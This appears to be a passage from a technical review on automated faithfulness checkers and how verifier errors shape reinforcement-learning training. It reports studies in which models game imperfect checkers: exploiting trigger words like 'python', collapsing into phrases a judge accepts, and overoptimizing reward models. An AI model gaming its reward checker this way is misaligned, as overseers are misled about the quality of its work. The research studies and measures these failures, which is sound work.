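### When unsupported claims are rare

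The useful rates for a reviewer are the catch rate c, which is the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate a, which is the share of supported claims that it flags. Since c = 1 − f and a = 1 − t, the difference c − a is again Youden's J.

Suppose that 2 percent of claims are unsupported, and that a checker flags 80 percent of unsupported claims (its catch rate) and 5 percent of supported ones (its false alarm rate). Among 1,000 claims, it flags 16 of the 20 unsupported ones and 49 of the 980 supported ones. That is 6.5 percent of all claims, and only about a quarter of the flags are right. On a benchmark where 30 percent of claims are unsupported, 87 percent of the same checker's flags would be right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that the share of correct flags depends on the material being checked, and that only the catch rate and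 the false alarm rate can carry over to new material.

Results from related tasks show how much a detector's usefulness depends on its false alarm rate. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests tools that look for fabricated references in papers. If 2 percent of references were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms, and even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each fabricated reference it caught. The results in *HalluPeer* (2026) are more encouraging. Experts found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 real peer reviews, or 1.7 percent. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B detector flagged 272 reviews, including all 20. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 with a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, or about three false alarms. The Qwen detector would suit an editor who must catch every case and has time to read 272 reviews, while Claude would suit almost everyone else. Twenty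 cases are too few to estimate either catch rate precisely.

This problem gets worse for a given checker as the models writing the answers improve. Godbole and Jia compared flags from the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck with human labels on RAGTruth answers. On one set of questions, annotators found 0.6 percent of GPT-4's claims unsupported, but MiniCheck flagged 4.3 percent. Even if MiniCheck caught every error, only about one in seven of its flags would be right.

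### Correcting the average

If the catch rate and the false alarm rate are known, simple algebra removes their effect on an average. Let p be the true share of unsupported claims and r the share that the checker flags. The flagged claims are the unsupported ones it catches and the supported ones it flags by mistake, so

r = c × p + a × (1 − p) = a + (c − a) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (r − a) / (c − a).

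For the checker above, the formula gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the correct share. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that grade answers, with the two rates estimated from a sample that people have labelled.

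By the same algebra, the flagged share equals the true share only when p = a / (a + 1 − c), which is 20 percent for this checker. The checker reports too many errors for systems whose true share is below 20 percent and too few for those above it, so an uncorrected leaderboard makes good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better.

The correction fails when J is close to zero, because the formula divides by J and so magnifies any mistake in the other numbers. It also fails when the flagged rate is close to the false alarm rate, which is normal when errors are rare. If the false alarm rate in the example were 6 percent instead of 5, the corrected estimate would be 0.7 percent instead of 2. At 7 percent it would be negative. When the false alarm rate is near 5 percent, estimating it to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 1,800 labelled supported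 claims.

A labelled sample can also contain too few examples of one class. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended products exist in a catalogue, one rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were below zero. The formula cannot give a useful estimate when a checker flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that reported no defects in one set of conversations with a customer-facing agent. If such a judge catches only a fifth of defects and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 50 percent, but a reported rate of zero reveals very little about the true rate.

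The correction fails most seriously when the judge's rates differ between the labelled sample and the material being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of errors changes, provided the judge's verdict depends only on the true label. But the experiments on rewording and prior knowledge suggest that checkers' verdicts also depend on other things. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much the rates differed for judges marking answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judge's rates on one model's answers, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence in one comparison. In simulations with a large enough difference in J, this shared correction was worse than no correction.

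### Comparing systems with checkers of equal accuracy

Godbole and Jia found that MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same average balanced accuracy on the faithfulness benchmark LLM-AggreFact, 77.4 and 76.2 percent, but often flagged different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either checker were flagged by both. A developer who reads flagged claims to find out what a system gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

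On ExpertQA, which contains long answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of supported claims and rejected 53 percent of unsupported ones. MiniCheck 7B had nearly the opposite rates, accepting 53 percent and rejecting 67 percent. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60 percent and a J of only 0.2, so neither would be a good basis for a correction on this dataset.

Differences like these produce very different scores for the same system. The table shows the results for one summariser on TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of interview summaries:

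| Source of the estimate | Unsupported claims | Summaries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the RoBERTa version have almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset (68.5 and 68.8 percent), but GPT-4 Turbo underestimates the share of unsupported claims and the RoBERTa version overestimates it, because they differ in how often they miss unsupported claims and wrongly flag supported ones. By the formula above, the share GPT-4 Turbo flags would be correct if about 6 percent of claims were unsupported, and the share the RoBERTa version flags would be correct if about 40 percent were. The true share is between the two.

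For GPT-4 Turbo, the estimate is off by 12.9 points for claims and 29.8 points for whole summaries. Across the dataset, errors are about twice as large for summaries as for claims. This doubling isn't a general rule, because when nearly every answer already contains an unsupported claim, as with some weak systems in the collection, further mistakes on claims barely change the share of failed answers.

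The checkers ranked systems more reliably than they scored them. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, Godbole and Jia compared which pairs of systems differed significantly according to human labels and according to each checker. On average, GPT-4 Turbo got 26 percent of the pairs wrong and MiniCheck 7B got 20 percent wrong, either by finding a significant difference where the labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. Neither checker rated the worse system significantly better, though the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck did so for one pair. On LFQA, where the systems' true error rates ranged from 7 to 79 percent, MiniCheck 7B got all 15 pairs right. A checker may therefore be able to tell a weak system from a strong one, even if it can't separate two strong ones.

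Godbole and Jia also tried to repair the scores. They took human labels for one system's answers in RAGTruth, used them to adjust MiniCheck 7B, and measured how far its estimates for the other five systems were from the truth. The figures are average errors in percentage points, with each system serving in turn as the labelled one:

| Material | No adjustment | Correction formula | Threshold set to match the labelled error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
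|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Web questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four sets, mainly because some of the labelled systems made so few errors. On CNN/DM, calibrating on GPT-3.5, where 0.8 percent of claims were unsupported, raised the average error from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Calibrating on Llama 2 13B, where 9.6 percent were unsupported, lowered it from 3.5 to 1.8. It was more reliable to choose a threshold at which the share of claims flagged matches the share labelled unsupported. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on every set.

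### Errors made before the check

A pipeline can make errors before the checker runs. The step that splits an answer into claims may leave out an unsupported claim, which then goes unchecked. It may also produce a claim too vague to verify, or add something that wasn't in the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example of such an addition, in which an extracted claim attributed the Curiosity rover to NASA although the original text didn't mention NASA. A checker might then reject a claim the writer never made.

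*VeriFastScore* (2025) reports a small manual review of a model that extracts and checks claims in one pass. The model invented no claims, but it left some out in about 29 percent of the cases examined, and about 10 percent of the extracted claims lacked details needed to verify them. *VetScore* (2026) reports a smaller problem in veterinary answers. Reviewers found problems in 11 of 120 split passages, and correcting them changed the average score over all 120 by only 0.006. The scores of the affected passages changed by 0.07 on average, so the errors affected individual passage scores more than the overall average.

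Splitting also gives the checker more chances to be wrong. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) describe a trade-off in which simpler claims are easier to judge but each extra claim introduces noise. On sentences from Wikipedia, FActScore-style splitting produced an average of 3.9 claims per sentence. It raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy from 54.8 to 56.9 percent but lowered the stronger MiniCheck 7B's from 80.0 to 71.1 percent. In another test, splitting a single-sentence claim into nine parts lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.85, while inputs with nine claims did best when split into six.

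Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, found that splitting claims into smaller ones improved verification only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every smaller claim didn't help and often made the results worse. For the study, people split 399 social media rumours into 1,169 smaller claims, with help from a language model, and marked the evidence for each.

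Passages missed in retrieval lower the true accept rate further. Suppose retrieval finds the necessary passage for 95 percent of supported claims and the checker accepts 95 percent of those. The combined true accept rate is about 90 percent, and the chance that a fully supported ten-claim answer passes falls from 60 to 36 percent.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced evidence through a fact-checking system to find where errors occurred. With small collections of passages chosen by annotators, the search retrieved all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although it had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases the language model declined to decide, and in the other 18 the system's validation rules overturned its decision.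 When the researchers replaced the small collections with full ones, such as all of Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and more elaborate search strategies didn't recover the loss. A poor final score therefore doesn't show whether a developer should improve the search, the checker or the rules around it.

In Godbole and Jia's chunking experiment, acceptance of supported claims fell most on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite. On sources of more than 500 words, MiniCheck 7B accepted 84.4 percent of supported claims when given the whole source but 63.3 percent when given one chunk at a time. Chunking also raised the share of unsupported claims it rejected from 86.5 to 90.6 percent. If errors were independent, a fully supported ten-claim answer would pass 18 percent of the time with whole sources and 1 percent of the time with chunks. On the interview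 summaries, the extra rejections happened to offset claims that the checker had wrongly accepted, so chunking moved some estimates of the systems' error rates closer to the truth.

### What oversight can correct

Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, but the individual verdicts are still wrong. In the catalogue audit, the judge made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, which left the estimated rate off by only 4 points. Pavlíček and colleagues sent 293 identical requests to the same model twice, with settings meant to make its output repeatable. Twenty verdicts changed, but the number of correct verdicts on each of the three datasets changed by only one. Someone comparing systems could ignore this variation, but it would matter to anyone relying on one of those 20 verdicts.

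A labelled sample can correct an average because it shows how often the checker errs in each direction, but it doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the example with rare errors, a flagged claim has about a one in four chance of being unsupported, and a reviewer has to read the source to find out whether it is. Flags can still save work. With the fine-tuned detector in *HalluPeer*, an editor would read less than a quarter of the reviews and find every known hallucination. That benefit depends on a person reading the flagged text, so it disappears if the system deletes or publishes text on the checker's verdict alone.

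A correction also stays valid only while the error rates it relies on hold. *HalluDetect* (2025) shows that a change of domain can make a checker less reliable. On answers from a legal chatbot, HHEM-2.1 caught 98 percent of hallucinations, but only 28 percent of its flags were right. The chatbot often made suggestions and asked questions, which the checker treated as unsupported claims. Changing the model that writes the answers can have the same effect, as Fiedler's comparison showed, and so can training a model on the checker's verdicts. Godbole and Jia therefore advise researchers who report that one system hallucinates less than another to validate the checker on claims from both. A company that updates its model every few months has to label a new sample each time, and the sample has to grow as the model's errors become rarer.

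## How reward errors steer training in theory and in controlled tests

Training with a faithfulness reward rewards a model for claims that a checker accepts. This changes which claims the model writes, so the checker soon scores a different mix of claims from the one used to measure its errors. If the checker rejects good answers and accepts bad ones at fixed rates, these errors mostly slow training. But if one recognisable kind of unsupported claim passes more often than others, the model can learn to write more of it.

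Most of the relevant research is on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, called a verifier, decides whether an answer earns a reward. The verifier might run a program against a set of tests or compare a number with an answer key. A faithfulness checker used as a reward has the same role.

### How GRPO reinforces answers

A common training method in this research is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each round has four steps:

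1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (four or eight in most of the experiments below).
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

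Suppose a model writes four answers about the Harwick library closure, and the checker accepts three. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the rejected one has an advantage of −1.73. If one of the accepted answers includes the unsupported sentence about the council's budget, that answer still gets the same advantage as the two sound ones. If the checker accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

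### Errors that depend only on whether an answer is good

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does when the checker's errors are random, meaning that the chance of acceptance depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to a prompt. With small training steps, p changes over time at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

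Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is Youden's J, the true accept rate minus the false accept rate. J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers. The other factors make learning slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, because few groups then contain both kinds to compare.

The sign of this expression depends only on J. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, however noisy the checker is. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, p rises and bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate". Even with a perfect checker, GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model already sometimes writes.

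On the ExpertQA answers discussed earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's J was 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21. According to the equation, a model trained with a checker that made random errors at these rates would still end up writing only supported claims, but slowly. Solving for p shows that it would need about seven times as many steps as with a perfect checker to reduce bad answers from 30 to 5 percent, and about 13 times as many to reduce them from 30 to 1 percent. If the number of training steps is fixed, the final model would therefore be worse.

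If the reward instead required the same checker to accept all ten claims in an answer, J for distinguishing fully supported answers from answers with one unsupported claim would be less than 0.01.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the test suites at random, ran each setting five times, and measured how many new problems the model solved on its first attempt:

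| J | False accept rate | False reject rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near J = 0, as predicted. The experiment couldn't confirm that noise leaves the end point unchanged, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still well behind.

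The two rows with a J of 0.3 also differ. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast p shrinks late in training, but by their own formulas the late stage favours the checker with false accepts. σ explains the difference better. When 87 percent of answers are bad, a checker that accepts most of them produces widely spread rewards, and the equation then gives less than half the training speed it gives for the checker with false rejects. When only 10 percent of answers are bad, training is slower with the checker that makes false rejects. Summaries and answers drawn from a source are often mostly sound, so random false rejects might slow training on these tasks more than random false accepts would.

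In another experiment with random errors, false accepts again did more harm than false rejects. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports an average score of 48.4 on six benchmarks after GRPO with clean rewards. The score was 47.8 when the verifier wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct answers and 46.8 when it wrongly accepted 10 percent of incorrect ones.

The distribution of errors within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. When each group had a 20 percent chance of having all its verdicts reversed, the model finished within one point of the clean result, though the uncertainty was more than one point. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so on average 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 60 percent of the learning signal remains. Reversing verdicts on single answers did more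 harm, even with a probability of only 10 percent, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in both the number and the pattern of their errors, so the comparison can't separate the effects of number and pattern. The judges' errors were no longer random flips, and the earlier experiments on overlap and prior belief suggest that a faithfulness checker's errors aren't random either.

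### When acceptance depends on the kind of sentence

An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer besides whether the answer is good. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a model writes four types of sentence equally often, and that each round of training multiplies each type's share by its accept rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. The rule is simpler than GRPO, which also favours types that are already common, and the accept rates are purely illustrative:

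| Sentence type | Supported? | Accept rate | Share at start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source | Yes | 0.98 | 25% | 35% | 64% |
| Copied with a small falsehood | No | 0.90 | 25% | 32% | 27% |
| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | 0.80 | 25% | 29% | 8% |
| Fabricated | No | 0.10 | 25% | 4% | 0% |

At the start, the checker accepts 89 percent of supported sentences and 50 percent of unsupported ones, so its average J is 0.39. If its errors were random, training would steadily remove the unsupported sentences. Instead, the fabrications disappear almost at once, but after ten rounds altered copies are slightly more common than at the start, and faithful paraphrases have nearly vanished, although all of them were supported.

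The checker also becomes less informative, even though it hasn't changed, because the model no longer makes the errors that are easy to catch. After ten rounds, the checker accepts 96 percent of the supported sentences that the model writes and 90 percent of the unsupported ones, so J has fallen to 0.06.

With many more rounds, plain copying replaces every other type of sentence. The model is then perfectly faithful, but of little use for questions that require combining or explaining passages. The outcome is worse if exact copying can't answer the question. With copied sentences removed and the other three types starting in equal shares, J is still positive, at 0.30, and the average accept rate rises from 60 to 88 percent over ten rounds. But the share of supported sentences falls from 33 to 24 percent and eventually approaches zero, because altered copies have the highest accept rate of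 the three.

A positive average J is therefore no guarantee. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition for reward to rise while correctness falls. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let a be the share of answers it accepts and w the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that correct answers make up a × (1 − w) of the total. Correctness falls when

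a × (rate of increase in w) > (1 − w) × (rate of increase in a).

For example, if the share of answers accepted rises from 60 to 80 percent, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 40 percent, then answers that are both accepted and correct fall from 54 to 48 percent of the total.

Moya and colleagues identify two mechanisms that can increase w. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so more common errors are reinforced more strongly. Second, the change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones can make accepted errors more likely still. For a faithfulness reward, that change might be towards staying close to the source's wording, which helps the model avoid fabrication but also favours altered copies of the source.

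They also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts in it would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Similarly, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to reduce these errors without also losing correct answers. Some outside information about correctness is necessary, such as human audits of a sample of accepted answers. In their experiments, including one with a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

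### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors in a setting where they could compute the right answer to every question. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a close relative of GRPO, and planted one kind of error at a time in a perfect verifier. They then tested the models on new sums:

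| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, sums correct | OLMo3-7B, sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
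| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered scores by at most a few points, except when OLMo was trained with random false rejects. Systematic false rejects did little harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false accepts had much worse effects. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The reward then did little to push the models toward exact answers, and accuracy plateaued. When the word "python" triggered acceptance, accuracy collapsed. The models wrote what looked like Python code followed by an invented result, rather than simply adding the word to a normal solution.

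The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, which lowered the initial false accept rate, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. The models apparently learned to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side was accepted.

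How often the model already used a trigger, and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average, helped explain the result. Egashira and colleagues trained separate models with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. Rewarding common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, while rewarding common phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before causing harm.

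By this reasoning, a checker that is too lenient towards near-copies of the source would more likely cause a plateau than a collapse, because models already copy often and copied sentences are supported more often than others. The effect of leniency towards filler phrases such as "The document discusses" is harder to predict, because these phrases can accompany a sound claim or replace it.

The trigger's consistency also mattered. When the "python" trigger worked only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models didn't exploit it. A model might still learn to exploit the checkers in the overlap experiment, even though they missed only about half of the unsupported claims that closely followed the source. Egashira and colleagues chose at random when the trigger worked, whereas a real checker may miss the same kinds of altered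 fact every time. A model could then learn which ones pass.

Using the perfect verifier for one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.

### Errors that came with a real test suite

A study of naturally occurring errors had a much milder result. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of each of three models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 Python problems from the public MBPP collection. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, which let many wrong programs through. The other was rewarded for passing a separate set of about 100 tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and scored all the models on new problems with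 the larger test sets.

In the main experiment, with five runs of 400 steps for each version, programs received 8.4 points more reward during training with the leaky tests than with the stricter ones. But accuracy on new problems was only 0.2 points lower with the leaky tests, and the statistical upper bound on this drop was 0.75 points. Wrongly accepted programs made up 14.5 percent of rewarded ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, so training didn't noticeably amplify them. Nor was there any growth when training continued to 800 steps.

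Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false accepts in the main experiment, judged 48 percent to be wrong programs, and attributed most of the rest to faults in the stricter tests or their inputs. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training apparently rewarded these mistakes without making them more common.

The way GRPO compares answers partly explains this. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrongly accepted one, both get the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't favour the wrong one. Errors get all the positive advantage only when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12 to 14 percent of groups with at least one accepted program. Even then, a bug that passes the tests for one problem may not help on the next.

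The "python" trigger, by contrast, worked on every question, so each reward for using it made the model more likely to use it on all of them. Faithfulness errors could resemble either case. A particular wrong date passes only with a particular source, but a model can learn to follow the source's wording closely while changing a detail, and it can do this with any document. Zhang's result also covers only small models and short training, so it is weak evidence about what a larger model might discover over a longer run.

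### What decides the outcome

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that an error's effect depends most on whether the model can find and reproduce it. They class Rad and colleagues' random flips as errors that mostly slow learning. They class the planted "python" and "Certainly" triggers as exploitable false accepts, which cause plateaus or collapse, and Zhang's leaky tests as systematic errors that the model can't exploit, which may inflate the reward or gradually lower accuracy.

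This classification resolves much of the apparent conflict, but it is easier to apply after training than before. Zhang's audit of 16 sample programs per problem predicted where wrong programs would collect rewards, but not whether training would make the model write more of them. The starting model also affects the outcome. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen already tuned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so it never discovered that trigger.

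Training seems especially likely to go wrong when an LLM judge provides the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which 94 percent of a model's outputs became the bare phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. They also cite a study in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the model worse, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Judges with 81 percent accuracy usually have a clearly positive J, so random-error theory would have predicted slow progress rather than a decline.

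Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of this evidence also comes from mathematics and code, which suit controlled tests because researchers can compute the right answer. But in arithmetic, an answer that only resembles the right one is wrong, whereas a summary that resembles its source is often faithful. Resemblance could therefore remain a useful shortcut for longer in faithfulness training, which would also make it harder to notice when the shortcut stops being useful.

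### Pushing a score too far

Many checkers return a score instead of a yes or no, and a model can raise its score without crossing any threshold. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model to provide the "gold" score instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against the smaller models.

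They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is zero if two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as the new model favours answers the old one rarely gave. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d).

In best-of-n, the model stays the same but writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the score being optimised keeps rising. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level at d = 5. A system that picks the draft with the highest checker score from many could therefore over-optimise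 without any training.

Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much the data helps. In its theory, the possible gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of labelled comparisons, whichever is smaller. With 100 times as many labels, the gain would keep growing for only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores. The theory assumes that answers' true values are independent and normally distributed, so it doesn't cover a reward that consistently overrates one kind of answer.

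A common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved when such a penalty can be enough. They write the reward as the answer's true value plus an error. Suppose the true value has no upper limit, the error is independent of it, and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. Then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. If the error has heavy tails, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward by occasionally giving an enormously overrated answer, while staying very close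 to the original model and being no more useful.

A checker whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can't produce enormous errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the reassuring half of their result doesn't apply either, because support is also bounded and a checker's errors are not independent of it if they vary with overlap or prior belief. Even errors that average zero at every level of true value can favor mediocre answers. In one of their examples, the reward is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, so the highest rewards go almost entirely to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value also explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since the reward models that Kwa's group examined appeared to have light tails.

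The three sentence types that remained without exact copying show how a bounded reward can produce the same rise and fall. When the reward is a type's accept rate and training reaches the best balance between reward and penalty, each type's starting share is multiplied by e^(accept rate/β), where β is now the strength of the KL penalty, and the shares are then rescaled. With the same illustrative accept rates as before:

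| KL penalty (β) | Average accept rate | Supported sentences |
|---|---|---|
| So strong that nothing changes | 60% | 33% |
| 0.41 | 80% | 41% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 27% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 1% |

A moderate penalty lets training remove most of the fabrications before altered copies replace the paraphrases. Weakening the penalty further keeps raising the reward but leaves most sentences unsupported. Choosing the right strength would require knowing the share of supported sentences at each setting, which can't be measured from the checker's verdicts.

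## What happens when models are trained to satisfy a faithfulness checker

Researchers can't compute the right answer for a summary as they did for sums and programs, so studies of real faithfulness rewards have to rely on human raters or other checkers. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used both in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*.

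### An entailment reward for summaries

Their summariser wrote a one-sentence summary of a news article, and an NLI model estimated the probability that the article entailed it. The reward was

(1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) − α × drift,

where drift is the KL divergence from the original summariser. The NLI model was the 11-billion-parameter one from the comparison by Honovich and colleagues.

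The articles came from XSum, a BBC collection that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary of the rest. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per method, and rejected a summary for even a slight deviation from the article:

| Summariser | Accepted by the NLI model | Supported, according to people | Covers the important content, according to people | Length in words |
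|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Trained only on examples the NLI model accepts | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that human raters judged to be supported by the source doubled. This is good evidence that a faithfulness reward can work, because the raters had no part in the training. They also thought the new summaries covered the important content better, so the gain didn't come from leaving that content out.

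The summaries became less detailed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the NLI verdict changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them the summariser had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had chosen a broader description, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" rather than that they landed in Florida. The effect was much stronger in the smallest summariser they tried, with 220 million parameters, which wrote summaries about half as long as the references.

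The NLI model also became worse at telling supported summaries from unsupported ones, because training removed the errors it could detect. If it accepted every summary that people found supported, its overall acceptance rate before training implies that it also accepted about half of the unsupported ones, since (63.9 − 27.3)/(100 − 27.3) is 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.88 after training with the weaker penalty. If it rejected some supported summaries, these false accept rates were higher. The figures are rough, because the NLI model scored the whole test set and people scored only a sample, but they imply that Youden's J fell from at most 0.50 to at most 0.12.

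Most of the remaining errors were small additions. Of 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, 28 added a detail such as a name, number or job title. One correctly called Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. The NLI model had accepted most of these summaries, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on knowledge from its training. Training didn't penalise the summariser for errors that the NLI model missed.

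### Faithfulness gained by copying

A summariser can also become more faithful by taking more of its words from the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured the effect of this alone. They sorted the training examples of a headline-writing dataset into four groups by the share of words taken from the source, and trained a model on each group without any special training in faithfulness. The model that copied least took 50 percent of its words from the source, and human judges rated its output faithful 71.8 percent of the time. For the model that copied most, the figures were 87 and 89.2 percent.

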